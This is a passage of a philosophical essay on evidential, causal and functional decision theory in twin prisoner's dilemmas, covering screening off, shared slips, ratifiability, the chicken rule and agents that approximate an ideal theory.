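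Whichever view agents take, the outcome may seem to confirm it. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will decide alike". In a prisoner's dilemma, this belief can be self-confirming. If both agents hold it, both cooperate, and so they do decide alike. If both instead believe that they decide independently, both defect, and neither sees anything that proves the belief wrong. On this account, one can regard CDT as accepting this second kind of self-confirming linking. The agents' payoffs depend on which belief they share, but they can't tell from the outcome whether they picked the right one.

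An agent might hope to be the only one that accepts the argument, so that it gets 3 while its twin cooperates. One contributor to the discussion below *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* explains why this is difficult. An agent could try to separate itself from similar agents by basing its choice on random noise, but they would have the same obvious motive to try this. An agent that already belongs to a small group of similar reasoners may have less to lose by defecting, since its choice is evidence about fewer others. But if all small groups reason this way, together they make up one large group.

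### Whether the regress ends in time

A defender of screening off could reply that an agent can know in advance that it accepts the argument, just as it can know its desires. It may have studied the argument last year, found it convincing, and defected in every twin dilemma since. It would then learn nothing new about its views by defecting today.

The evidentialist will ask whether the agent also knows that it will keep accepting the argument after noticing the disadvantage of doing so. The defender can say that it knows this too, because it thought about the disadvantage last year. The evidentialist can then ask the same question about the agent's response to this exchange. Each side seems able to answer the other indefinitely, but the agent has to act eventually, so its deliberation must have a last step.

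If the agent were already certain of the result of the last step, that step could not change its mind, and its deliberation would have ended earlier. So either the agent reaches certainty, which leaves *p* or *q* undefined, or it begins the last step with some doubt about the result. If it has some doubt, the size of Δ depends on how much of that doubt it shares with the other agent.

Suppose the agent expects to defect. Let *d* be the probability that its last piece of reasoning changes its mind, and assume that it would change the other agent's mind as well. Let *e* now be the probability that a private mistake makes the agent do the opposite of what it concluded, and let the other agent make such mistakes independently at the same rate. When both numbers are small, Δ is approximately *d*/(*d* + *e*). The table gives the exact values, rounded, when *e* is 1%:

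| Chance that the last step changes both minds (*d*) | Δ | The EDT agent's preferred act |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | cooperate |
| 1% | 0.49 | cooperate |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | defect |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | defect |

The preferred act changes where *d* is about half of *e*. The regress can therefore end before the moment of choice, but only if the agent has gone over the argument so thoroughly that it is no more than about half as likely to change its mind as to act by mistake. Someone who first meets the argument while facing the dilemma is far from this point, though a philosopher who has taught it for thirty years may well have reached it.

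If the agents are exact twins, *e* is effectively zero, because they make all the same mistakes. Δ then stays at 1 for any *d* above zero, in line with Skyrms's result about exact twins.

### Whether the correlation has a correct value

So far, *a* has been a number that the agents could estimate well or badly. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that such correlations may have no objectively correct value. In his example, Alice and Bob face a prisoner's dilemma and know each other's programs. The programs are about equally complex, so neither player can easily work out what the other will do. Alice may notice that Bob's program tends to defect when it hits an error, which makes her slightly more confident that he will defect. She may also notice that the two programs are structured similarly, or that the same training method produced both, and infer that they will probably make the same choice. If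 she follows EDT and is confident enough of this, she cooperates.

Soto worries about how Alice could check her estimate. If she cooperates, Bob's act tests *p*, her estimate of how likely he is to cooperate if she does, but nothing tests *q*, her estimate of how likely he is to cooperate if she defects. It was always a mathematical fact that her program would cooperate in this situation, so asking what Bob's would have done if hers had defected is a little like asking which theorems would be true if some digit of π were different. Mathematicians can check the digit and the theorems, but they can't check what would have followed from a different digit.

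Two agents could therefore agree about all the mathematics they can verify and still disagree about Δ. Suppose one agent sets both *p* and *q* at 0.1 and always defects. If the agents it meets cooperate one time in ten, its record matches its estimate exactly. Another agent sets *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1 and always cooperates, and its record may also match its estimate exactly. Because each agent always makes the same choice, neither has tested its estimate for the other choice.

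The result can be a lasting failure to cooperate. Alice considers adopting a commitment that would help both of them if Bob adopted it too. Using her rules of thumb, she predicts that he would respond badly, so she drops the idea. Bob would have reciprocated under his own rules of thumb. Both lose out, but neither has seen a prediction fail, so neither has a reason to think differently next time. Talking may not help, because Bob would have to judge what Alice's words imply about how her program would act in various circumstances, which is the kind of judgement they disagree about. An occasional random act of cooperation could reveal what they have been missing, but random acts can also disrupt cooperation that is going well.

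Soto thinks this is unlikely to be decisive for very capable reasoners. Ways of thinking that predict mathematics well may be similar everywhere, and agents that share them would tend to agree about correlations too. He gives a 20% chance that superintelligences would fail to coordinate for this reason, assuming coordination is their only goal.

His argument doesn't favour screening off either. Δ is zero only if *p* and *q* are equal, and an agent that always defects can check this no better than Alice can check that they differ. The argument is weakest for exact twins. If Alice knows that Bob's program and inputs are identical to hers, she must set *a* to 1, because any lower value contradicts what she knows.

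For agents that are merely similar, past cases can sometimes help. Suppose many comparable pairs have faced the same dilemma, and the second agent matched the first in 80% of the cases where the first cooperated and 80% of the cases where it defected. An agent with no better information then has ordinary statistical grounds for setting *a* at 0.8. The distant agents in ECL have no such record of one another. Even a long record may leave out what an agent most needs to know. If a thousand pairs all defected, the record would show perfect agreement but not what happens when one agent cooperates.

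## Evidence from an act one is already sure not to perform

A philosopher who has defended the screening-off argument for thirty years may be quite certain that she will defect against a similar agent. For her, *q*, the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects, is just the probability that the other cooperates. To find Δ she also needs *p*, the probability that the other cooperates given that she cooperates:

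*p* = P(both cooperate) / P(she cooperates)

Both numbers on the right are zero, so *p* has no value and Δ is undefined.

This problem arises where the argument's premises seem safest, when an agent's considerations *K* settle what it will do and the agent has worked out what that is. According to step 4, the act adds nothing to what the agent already learned from *K*, which is trivially true of the act it will perform. But step 5 is the claim that Δ is zero, and Δ compares that act with the rejected one. The derivation of step 4 can't supply the comparison, because it would also need probabilities conditional on the rejected act, and these are undefined. If Δ were zero, the agent would have a view about what the rejected act would indicate, but an agent that is certain of its act has no such view, or at least its probabilities don't contain one.

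Skyrms likewise calls it ill-defined whether evidential and causal values agree at the moment of action, because by then the rejected acts no longer have an evidential value. He also shows that seemingly modest self-knowledge is enough to produce this situation. Suppose an agent knows that it will think its problem over and then choose the act with the highest causal expected value, and knows which act it would choose after each result its thinking might have. Such an agent must give taking one box in Newcomb's problem a probability of zero from the outset, and must do the same for cooperating in the twin dilemma. Skyrms remarks that self-knowledge of this kind "in a curious way" leaves no probabilities on which the two theories would conflict. They don't conflict because one of the values that EDT compares is missing, not because they rank the acts alike.

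Anyone who claims that Δ is zero for such an agent must therefore also specify what the rejected act would have indicated. One way is to give the act a tiny probability and see what happens to Δ as that probability shrinks toward zero.

### Slips that two agents may share

Suppose two similar agents have both decided to cooperate, and each knows this. Each has a small probability ε of slipping and defecting by accident. With probability λ, a single cause determines whether both slip or neither does. Otherwise, their slips are independent.

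If the agent has cooperated, it did not slip, so the other defects only if the slips are independent and the other is unlucky. If the agent has defected, it slipped, so the other cooperates only if the slips are independent and the other is lucky. Therefore:

- *p* = 1 − (1 − λ)ε
- *q* = (1 − λ)(1 − ε)
- Δ = *p* − *q* = λ

The probability of a slip has cancelled out. Δ equals λ when slips are common, and it still equals λ in the limit as they become vanishingly rare. The table gives approximate values when each agent slips once in a million times:

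| λ | *p* | *q* | Δ | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | The EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | prefers defecting |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.4 | prefers defecting |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | prefers cooperating |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | prefers cooperating |

Pairs of agents from different rows behave almost identically. If ε is exactly zero, they all cooperate every time, so no one can infer λ from their behavior. The same is true if both agents have decided to defect and might cooperate by accident. Assuming that Δ vanishes as agents like these approach certainty therefore means assuming that λ is zero.

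The right value of λ depends on how one imagines the unexpected act coming about. If the agent's finger twitches, that is no evidence about the other agent's finger, and λ is close to zero. If the two agents are machines of the same make with the same faulty switch, λ may be close to 1. A late argument that changes the agent's mind would probably change a similar agent's mind too, and it has the same effect on Δ, although it isn't strictly a slip.

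When the act could come about in more than one way, Δ depends on which way is more likely. If the chance that both agents change their minds together is one in a million and the chance of a private mistake is one in a thousand, Δ is about 0.001. If those chances are swapped, Δ is about 0.999. Both agents are almost certain what they will do in either case, so making them even more certain does not determine the value of Δ.

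The forum post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses limits of this kind for a simpler puzzle, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent is certain to take the $5, its probabilities don't rule out the absurd belief that taking the $10 would have left it with nothing, and that belief would give it a reason to keep taking the $5. The post defines what an impossible act would indicate by starting from distributions that give every possibility a nonzero probability and taking limits. This works well for the two bills because someone who takes the $10 has $10, whatever led them to take it. For similar agents, the same method gives λ, but λ still has to be specified.

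### Jeffrey's ratifiable acts

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey discussed the rule of choosing only *ratifiable* acts. An act is ratifiable if it looks at least as good as every alternative once you suppose that you have finally decided on it. Sobel quotes another version of the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

The test asks how good defecting looks to an agent who has decided to cooperate, so the agent must give some probability to deciding on one act and performing the other. Jeffrey assumed that, given a prisoner's decision, what he then does is no further evidence about the other prisoner.

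Suppose twins always make the same decision, but each slips 10% of the time when carrying it out, independently of the other. If the agent has decided to cooperate, its twin has too, so the twin cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever the agent ends up doing. Cooperating is then worth 1.7 and defecting 2.7, so cooperating isn't ratifiable. If the agent has instead decided to defect, its twin cooperates with probability 0.1. Defecting is then worth 0.3 and cooperating −0.7, so defecting is ratifiable. The rule therefore recommends defecting, as Jeffrey wanted.

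Jeffrey's rule does so without any causal notions, which was part of its appeal to him. Its only addition to EDT is to treat decisions as separate from acts and prior to them. The rule also requires less of the agent than Eells's argument does. A woman who doesn't know how much she wants approval can still suppose that she has decided to cooperate, and on that supposition the desire has already influenced her decision. Sobel suggests that Jeffrey may have moved from Eells's defence to this rule partly because it could guide less sophisticated people.

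### Van Fraassen's objection

In the same book, Jeffrey reported Bas van Fraassen's objection to the rule, which is that whatever stops one prisoner from carrying out his decision may also stop the other. In the passage Sobel quotes, such influences "are likely to work on him, too, and to the same effect." One prisoner's failure to carry out his decision is then evidence that the other failed too, and supposing a decision no longer removes the correlation between their acts.

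Suppose that the twins still make the same decision and each still slips 10% of the time, but that both slip together 8% of the time. If they have decided to cooperate, there is an 88% chance that neither slips and a 2% chance for each twin that it alone slips. So:

- *p* = 0.88/0.90 ≈ 0.98
- *q* = 0.02/0.10 = 0.20
- Δ ≈ 0.78

The table compares these twins with the earlier ones, whose independent slips coincide only 1% of the time:

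| Both slip | Supposed decision | *p* | *q* | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Is the decision ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | cooperate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 2.70 | no |
| 1% | defect | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.30 | yes |
| 8% | cooperate | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.93 | 0.60 | yes |
| 8% | defect | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.07 | no |

With shared slips, only cooperating is ratifiable. The result changes when both twins slip together 4% of the time, which makes λ exactly 1/3. Jeffrey remained sure that defecting was right, so he gave up the view that ratifiability always identifies the right choice. In a later chapter, *Decision*, he instead asked whether changes in an agent's probability judgements over time could show that the agent sees an act as merely a symptom of something it would like to bring about.

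Sobel doubts that shared slips are plausible. A prisoner who has decided to confess might have a stroke, or someone might secretly give him a drug that alters what he says, but it would be strange to expect the same accident to happen to both prisoners. A change of mind doesn't count, because the test supposes that the decision is final. Sobel is probably right about two people in separate cells, but two calculators of the same model may both have a key that sticks in hot weather. Sobel also thinks that plausibility matters little, since even an unlikely case refutes a rule meant to be general.

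Sobel's own objection again uses the man who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. Suppose the man has decided to go to the lobby. If he then fails to get there, the reason probably has nothing to do with popcorn, so he still expects to find some, and going is ratifiable. Suppose instead that he has decided to stay in his seat. If he finds himself going anyway, the hidden signal has probably moved him, which means there is popcorn. Going therefore looks better even if he has decided to stay, so staying isn't ratifiable, although Sobel thinks staying is the only sensible thing to do.

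This case shows that a slip away from one decision can be evidence of something quite different from a slip away from the other. The same could be true of twins. Perhaps a hidden sympathy sometimes overcomes a decision to defect, usually in both twins at once, while decisions to cooperate fail only through accidents that affect one twin alone. If the rates are those in the table, neither decision is ratifiable. If instead decisions to cooperate fail for shared reasons and decisions to defect fail only through such accidents, both are ratifiable. Jeffrey's rule then recommends neither decision in the first case and both in the second, even though they are incompatible.

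### Whether the evidence of a slip should guide a choice

Self-knowledge can't remove a correlation between slips because, as *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* observes of van Fraassen's twins, a slip doesn't depend only on the agent's beliefs, desires and deliberation. Eells's defence therefore needs a further assumption about slips, and the paper formulates one that it calls *symmetric fallibility*. For a given act by the other agent, the agent must be exactly as likely to decide to cooperate and slip into defecting as to decide to defect and slip into cooperating. The two kinds of slip then cancel out, so if the agent's decisions are no evidence about the other agent, its acts are no evidence either.

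An agent that is certain of its decision can't meet the condition of symmetric fallibility if it ever slips, because no slips in the opposite direction cancel the ones it makes. If it never slips, it meets the condition, but the rejected act has zero probability and Δ is undefined. Symmetric fallibility therefore can't establish that Δ is zero in the limiting case. To get that result, one has to assume directly that the slips are independent.

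Eells and Sober argue that an agent facing van Fraassen's kind of correlation isn't in a proper decision problem. If it believes that some outside cause will make its act fit the facts however its deliberation turns out, it has little reason to deliberate. They also suggest that decision theory becomes less appropriate as this influence grows, so EDT gives bad advice only to the extent that it is inappropriate to use. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* replies that correlated slips usually fall far short of making an act inevitable, so EDT would still fail in problems where deliberation is at least partly appropriate.

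The twins in the table support this reply, since they carry out their decisions nine times out of ten. The general model supports it more strongly. Even if the twins slip only once in a million times, so that their deliberation controls their acts almost perfectly, the same λ gives a Δ of 0.78.

Eells and Sober's suggestion does better if the agent is less sure what it will decide. Suppose it is ten times more likely to arrive privately at the opposite decision than to slip. An unexpected act would then probably result from such a decision, and Δ would be only about 0.07. Shared slips matter most to an agent that has almost ruled out every other cause of an unexpected act.

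There is a simpler reason to disregard slips, which is that nobody can choose to make one. If an agent defects because defecting looked better, it has changed its decision. On this view, the agent should compare deciding to cooperate with deciding to defect. Its expected payoff from either decision is three times the probability that the other cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates itself. For twins who always decide alike and slip 10% of the time:

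- deciding to cooperate is worth 3 × 0.9 − 0.9 = 1.8
- deciding to defect is worth 3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2

These values don't depend on whether the slips are shared. Applied to decisions, EDT favours cooperating for both pairs of twins, although ratifiability favours opposite choices for the two pairs. A causalist will answer that one twin's decision doesn't cause the other's any more than its act does. That may be right, but the objection applies to EDT in general and doesn't rely on screening off.

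A defender of screening off can't easily appeal to slips, whether or not the evidence they give is relevant to choice. If it is relevant, van Fraassen's example shows that self-knowledge need not make an agent's act independent of its twin's. If it is irrelevant, the independence of private slips can't show that Δ is zero. In that case, an agent already certain of its decision must ask what the opposite decision would have indicated, and that decision also has zero probability.

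Skyrms's definition of ratifiability doesn't involve slips. The agent supposes that it performs an act, updates its beliefs about the world accordingly, and then uses those beliefs to compare the *causal* expected values of all its acts. In the twin dilemma, an agent that supposes it cooperates may expect its twin to cooperate too, but defecting still has the higher causal expected value. Because the definition compares acts as CDT does, cooperating is never ratifiable, even if the agent's act is perfect evidence about its twin. But to apply this definition, the agent must first judge which facts its act can't influence, and Jeffrey had hoped to do without such causal judgements.

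Causalists don't all accept that ratifiability matters, even in this form. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses a puzzle with three acts and a reliable predictor who forecasts only whether the agent will perform the third:

| | Predictor expects C | Predictor doesn't expect C |
|---|---|---|
| **Act A** | 5 | 1 |
| **Act B** | 2 | 3 |
| **Act C** | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. If the agent performs A, the predictor probably didn't expect C, and B would have been better. If the agent performs C, the predictor probably expected it, and A would have been better. Eells and Harper conclude that B is the right choice. The paper instead recommends A to an agent that initially thinks it more than 50% likely that the predictor expects C. According to the paper, being content with one's choice afterwards is pleasant, but rationality doesn't require it.

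### Agents that cannot foresee their acts

Another way to keep Δ defined is to design the agent so that it can never rule out any of its acts. The forum post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes a program that can read its own code and the code of its surroundings. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT.) The program can also find out whether a given statement has a proof in a formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. It chooses as follows:

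1. If the system proves that the program will not perform some act, the program performs that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act, the program looks for a proof that performing the act would bring a certain payoff.
3. It performs the act with the highest payoff.

The first step is the *chicken rule*, which the post calls playing chicken with the universe. Under this rule, the program performs any act that the system proves it won't perform. If the system proves only true statements, it can never prove this about any act, because the program would then perform the act and make the statement false. So the program never has to apply the rule, and it can't exclude any of its acts by proof.

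Without the rule, the program could run into the logical counterpart of dividing zero by zero. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false assumption, so a program that had proved it would defect could also prove that cooperating would bring it a million, or that cooperating would cost it a million. Either proof might affect what it did.

In the post's example, Newcomb's predictor decides whether to fill the opaque box by running the program's code. The program can then prove that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and that taking both brings $1,000. The same reasoning applies to an exact twin, which must return whatever the program returns. The program can prove that it gets 2 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it cooperates.

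This is a clear case of an agent knowing *K* without screening anything off. The program has access to all its inputs and its rule of choice, so premise 3 of the argument for twins is true of it, but it can't prove which act they lead to before it acts. The chicken rule keeps the program in this position permanently, whereas an agent that hasn't finished its reasoning is in it only temporarily.

The rule helps less when the agents are only similar, because if the other agent runs a different program, there may be no proof of what each act would lead to. In that case, the post's program gives no useful advice. An agent that used probabilities could still act. The rule would stop it from proving what it will do, but after cooperating a thousand times, it might still reasonably be almost certain that it would cooperate again. Δ would then depend on why it thought it might do otherwise, which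 is the same question about λ.

The chicken rule also doesn't settle what the philosopher should do. She can foresee that she will defect, and she has no reason to cooperate merely to prove herself wrong. A designer may have a good reason to build the rule into an agent, but that doesn't show that an agent without it is mistaken when it predicts its own act.

### Occasional random acts

Designers can also make an agent perform each act at random on rare occasions, which is called *exploration*. Every act then has a nonzero probability, so probabilities conditional on any act are always defined. But the agent may still know very little about itself.

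*Smoking Lesion Steelman* gives an example with robots. Half of them love smoking and gain 10 from it. The others don't care for it and lose 1 if they smoke, because they have to pay for something to smoke. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys every one of them, whether it smokes or not. Any robot that is destroyed loses 100. The robots act on their desires but can't observe them, which blocks the tickle defence. They follow EDT, with a small probability of exploring.

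Robots that don't love smoking smoke only when they explore. If smoke-lovers did the same, smoking would not be evidence of being on the hunter's list, so they would smoke for pleasure. But if they all smoked, smoking would be strong evidence of being on the list, and they would stop. When exploration is rare, the equilibrium is for smoke-lovers to smoke about one and a half times as often as the others. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, compared with about 50% for one that abstains. The increase of 10 percentage points in the chance of destruction lowers expected utility by 10, which exactly offsets the pleasure of smoking. Almost all smoke-lovers therefore give up something harmless because of what a few rare acts would indicate. This remains true however rare the acts are, just as Δ stays at λ however rarely agents slip.

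The post presents the case as a problem for EDT, though it admits that the robots are badly designed. A reader's comment changes the payoffs so that a robot's ignorance of its own desires misleads a CDT robot instead. Smoking now makes a smoke-lover happy and then terribly ill, so it is worth 10 if the hunter is coming and −90 if not, while abstaining is worth 0. A CDT robot that thinks it is equally likely to be either type values smoking at −40 and abstains. But any robot with these desires is a smoke-lover, so the hunter is coming and it should smoke. An EDT robot does smoke, because it can treat its smoking as proof that it is a smoke-lover.

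When similar agents know their own decisions, only the random part of their behaviour is still uncertain. Suppose two of them have decided to cooperate, but each defects at random once in a thousand times. If each generates its own random numbers, one agent's random defection is no evidence about the other's. Δ is then zero, so an EDT agent that knows all this will want to change its decision and defect. If both read their random numbers from the same printed table, they defect on the same occasions, so Δ is 1 and cooperating looks better. EDT thus recommends opposite actions to the two pairs because only one pair shares its random numbers, even though the pairs may be equally alike in their beliefs, desires and reasoning.

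## How functional decision theory replies

An FDT agent would give both pairs the same advice. The two agents in each pair run the same function, and their random numbers don't depend on what it returns. If it returns cooperation, each agent cooperates 999 times in a thousand and has an expected payoff of 1.998. If it returns defection, and random acts are equally rare, each has an expected payoff of 0.002. Sharing a table of random numbers changes neither figure.

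FDT can therefore recommend cooperation without considering Δ. For exact twins, this fully answers the screening-off argument, because that argument is about Δ. But for agents that are merely similar, FDT can rule out cooperation even when they know nothing about themselves.

### How FDT evaluates an act

In the procedure that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the agent has a set of probabilities and a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. Some points in the graph stand for ordinary facts, such as what the twin does. Others stand for the outputs of mathematical functions, including the agent's own decision function. To evaluate an act, the agent:

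1. sets the output of its decision function to that act
2. cuts every arrow leading into that output, so that whatever lies upstream keeps the probability it already had
3. follows the arrows leading out and revises everything downstream, including its own act and any other act that depends on the same function
4. calculates its expected payoff in the resulting picture.

CDT can use the same procedure, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, but it sets the agent's physical act instead of the function's output. The agent's act doesn't cause the twin's, so a CDT agent expects the same act from the twin whichever option it considers.

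Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between dependence and correlation with a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever her calculator shows. If the calculator had shown something else, she would have written something else. Suppose her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. This would be true even if one factory had painted both, since the factory would be a common cause of the two colours.

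When the agent faces an exact twin, both acts depend on the output of the function that both agents run, so the agent compares 2 with 0. It still makes this comparison after learning all of its considerations *K* and everything about the upbringing that produced them. These facts either influence the output or help specify which function the agent runs, and neither kind changes what depends on the output.

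Yudkowsky and Soares's formula uses the agent's beliefs, graph and observations to identify the output that the agent sets. Knowing these things therefore helps an FDT agent identify that output. This self-knowledge doesn't compete with the act as evidence about the twin, whereas under EDT it does.

The comparison still works when the agent is certain of its act, even though that certainty leaves Δ undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that Eells's metatickle works in Newcomb's problem by pushing the agent's probability of taking one box to zero. An FDT agent can still set its function's output to an act that has zero probability. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the objection that an FDT agent should take both boxes once it is nearly certain that it will take one, and so nearly certain that the box is full. They reply that for the agent to take both, its function would have to return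 a different output, and the prediction depends on that output too. Similarly, for exact twins, if the function had returned defection, the twin would also have defected.

FDT also recommends smoking in the lesion case, without relying on the tickle defense, because the cancer doesn't depend on the output of the agent's decision function. An FDT agent can therefore both smoke and cooperate with its exact twin, the combination many evidentialists want.

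### Supposing that a function returns something else

What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's function returns cooperation, then "my function returns defection" is as impossible as "6288 + 1048 is 3159." Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a *counterpossible*. FDT needs to evaluate counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory general account of how to evaluate them. They call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

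In defence of Yudkowsky and Soares, mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved conjecture that may turn out to be false. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a deterministic CDT agent can perform only one act but still has to imagine performing others. But the acts that agent imagines are only contrary to fact, whereas a different output from the FDT agent's decision function is contrary to mathematics. The FDT agent's graph has to specify what would follow from that output, and they say that nobody yet has a method for discovering such a graph from observation, as Pearl has for causal graphs.

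Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most people can avoid the problem. They don't know which algorithm they use, so "my algorithm returns defection" can mean that whichever algorithm they turn out to have returns defection. This is an ordinary possibility, because they might have had a different algorithm. An agent does have to suppose something impossible if it is certain it would use the same algorithm whatever that algorithm returned. Kocurek's examples include artificial agents that can read their own code, and a decision theorist so convinced of one theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended.

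An agent that knows all of *K*, including its rule of choice, may well be in this position. So the self-knowledge that the screening-off argument requires can force FDT to reason about impossibilities. Kocurek thinks FDT can do this. Philosophers have several theories of counterpossibles, and he favours treating them as temporary reinterpretations of the words used to state them.

His solution for less self-aware people seems to work better for predictors than for twins. If an agent had used a different algorithm, a predictor who had studied the agent would have predicted accordingly. But a twin's algorithm comes from its own history, not from studying the agent. The agent can therefore imagine having a different algorithm while the twin keeps the old one, in which case defecting is better. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related variant of FDT in which the agent asks, "What if I used a different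 function?" They find that in Newcomb's problem the agent must also suppose that its predictors treat its actual function as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the original difficulty. For exact twins, too, the agent has to suppose something about the function they share, not just about itself.

### Similar agents with different functions

Suppose two agents had the same teacher but ended up with different decision functions. When an FDT agent sets its own function's output, it cuts the arrow from the teacher to that function. The other agent's function isn't downstream of its own, so the FDT agent assigns the same probability to the other agent cooperating whether it is evaluating cooperation or defection for itself.

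The two-type model shows what this costs if the two agents run distinct functions:

| What the agent knows | Δ | The EDT agent | Chance that the other cooperates, under FDT | FDT value of cooperating | FDT value of defecting | The FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not its type | 0.64 | cooperates | 0.5 for either output | 0.5 | 1.5 | defects |
| It is of the first type | 0 | defects | 0.9 for either output | 1.7 | 2.7 | defects |
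| It is of the second type | 0 | defects | 0.1 for either output | −0.7 | 0.3 | defects |

Self-knowledge removes a correlation that had given the EDT agent a reason to cooperate. The FDT agent ignores that correlation even before it introspects, so introspection can't make it defect more than it already does. Between agents like these, FDT recommends the same choice as CDT.

FDT can't simply restore the arrow from the teacher, because its proponents have a reason for cutting such arrows. In XOR Blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter, which says that it was sent if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and the owner will pay the predictor $1,000, or the house has termites and the owner won't pay. Once the owner has the letter, paying is proof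 that the house is sound, so under EDT she pays. Yet nothing she does affects the termites. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence doesn't help, even if she knows herself perfectly. Her act and the termites are connected through the letter, which depends on both. An FDT agent refuses to pay because the termites aren't downstream of its function. The lesson two agents once shared isn't downstream of their function either.

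### The chance that the other runs the same function

An agent may not know whether the other runs its function. Let *s* be the probability that it does, and suppose that it otherwise cooperates with probability *r* whatever the agent's function returns. Then, under FDT:

- value of cooperating = 3(*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*) − 1
- value of defecting = 3(1 − *s*)*r*

The difference is 3*s* − 1, so an FDT agent cooperates when *s* is greater than 1/3. The value of *r* does not affect its choice. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, an FDT agent stops cooperating when it meets a CDT agent, because *s* is then zero.

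Self-knowledge can change this choice only by raising or lowering *s*. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and the agent is about to learn whether its decision rule is common or peculiar. Learning that the rule is common would raise *s* to 0.9, while learning that it is peculiar would lower *s* to 0.1 and lead the agent to defect. The two discoveries must be equally likely beforehand, because a coherent agent's present probability is the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. An FDT agent therefore can't expect self-knowledge to lower *s* on average, but an EDT agent in the two-type model knows that Δ will drop to zero whichever type it turns out to be.

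EDT has the same threshold of 1/3, but it also counts correlations between different functions. Suppose *s* is 0.2, Δ would be 0.5 if the functions were different, and the agent's act gives no evidence about whether they are different. Then Δ is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 overall. An EDT agent prefers cooperating by 0.8, while an FDT agent prefers defecting by 0.4.

The opposite disagreement can occur when two agents run the same function but carry it out unreliably. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in their example of calculators, one of which might be hit by a cosmic ray and show the wrong sum. These errors enter the graph after the function's output, so they weaken the dependence but leave the arrows in place. Suppose each agent independently does the opposite of what the function returns 30% of the time. If the function returns cooperation, an agent can expect 3 × 0.7 − 0.7 = 1.4, and if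 it returns defection, 3 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6. An FDT agent therefore cooperates. An EDT agent that evaluates its act and thinks the two outputs equally likely defects, because its Δ is only 0.16.

So FDT can treat two agents' choices as linked even if the agents make many errors in running the same function, but not if their functions differ at all. When two agents resemble each other imperfectly, it is often unclear which case applies. If one agent was meant to be a copy of the other but has a small defect in its reasoning, one could say that it runs the same function with errors or that it correctly runs a slightly different function.

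### Two approximations of one ideal theory

A 2022 forum post, *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, argues that real agents nearly always run different functions. It discusses FDT together with updateless decision theory, which chooses policies in advance instead of single acts, and compares two versions of the updateless theory. If U(*o*) is the value of an outcome *o*, each version chooses the policy π with the highest total over all outcomes:

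- the *causal version* uses Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* would result if the theory were to select π)
- the *conditional version* uses Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | the theory selects π)

The causal version supposes a different output, much as FDT does, while the conditional version treats the output as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar evidential form of FDT in a footnote and say that some functional decision theorists hope to develop it. They didn't use it because they lacked a definition of probabilities conditional on false logical statements.

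If two agents followed either theory perfectly, they would be exact twins in the dilemma and would cooperate. But the post points out that no real agent can follow a theory perfectly. One agent might estimate expected values from random samples, for instance, while another uses rules of thumb for plans too complicated to work out. The post treats a decision theory as a huge table that assigns an act to every situation. The tables for two approximations of the theory will almost certainly differ somewhere, so the approximations are different functions.

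In the post's model, each approximation does what the ideal theory would recommend with some probability, which might depend on how much computing power the agent has. Given the ideal recommendation, the two approximations are independent. The ideal theory influences both, much as a shared teacher would influence two agents, though here the common influence is logical. Suppose each approximation follows the ideal recommendation 90% of the time, and neither agent knows that recommendation but considers the two acts equally likely. This gives the same numbers as the two-type model. The conditional version calculates a Δ of 0.64 and cooperates. The causal version sets the output of its own approximation, finds that this doesn't affect the other agent's approximation, and defects.

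The post acknowledges that it has no firm account of what it means for one logical fact to cause another. Roughly, one statement causes another if we prove it first and then use it to prove the other. Two statements are merely correlated if learning one is evidence about the other, for example because both depend on a third. By this standard, cooperation is still possible if one agent gets its approximation by adding noise to the other's recommendations, because the original is then a cause of the copy. The post similarly suggests that the causal version would take one box if Newcomb's predictor modelled the agent's own approximation, but might take two if she were just a very good psychologist.

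A defender of the causal version can say that the agents might happen to use the same approximation, and *s* is the probability that they do. The post argues that *s* would be far too small, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference would break the dependence. This is convincing for one counterpart, but less so for a very large number. If *n* agents could each add 3 to the agent's payoff, and each has probability *s* of running its function, cooperating is better when 3*ns* is greater than 1. With *s* at one in a million, that takes about 333,000 agents.

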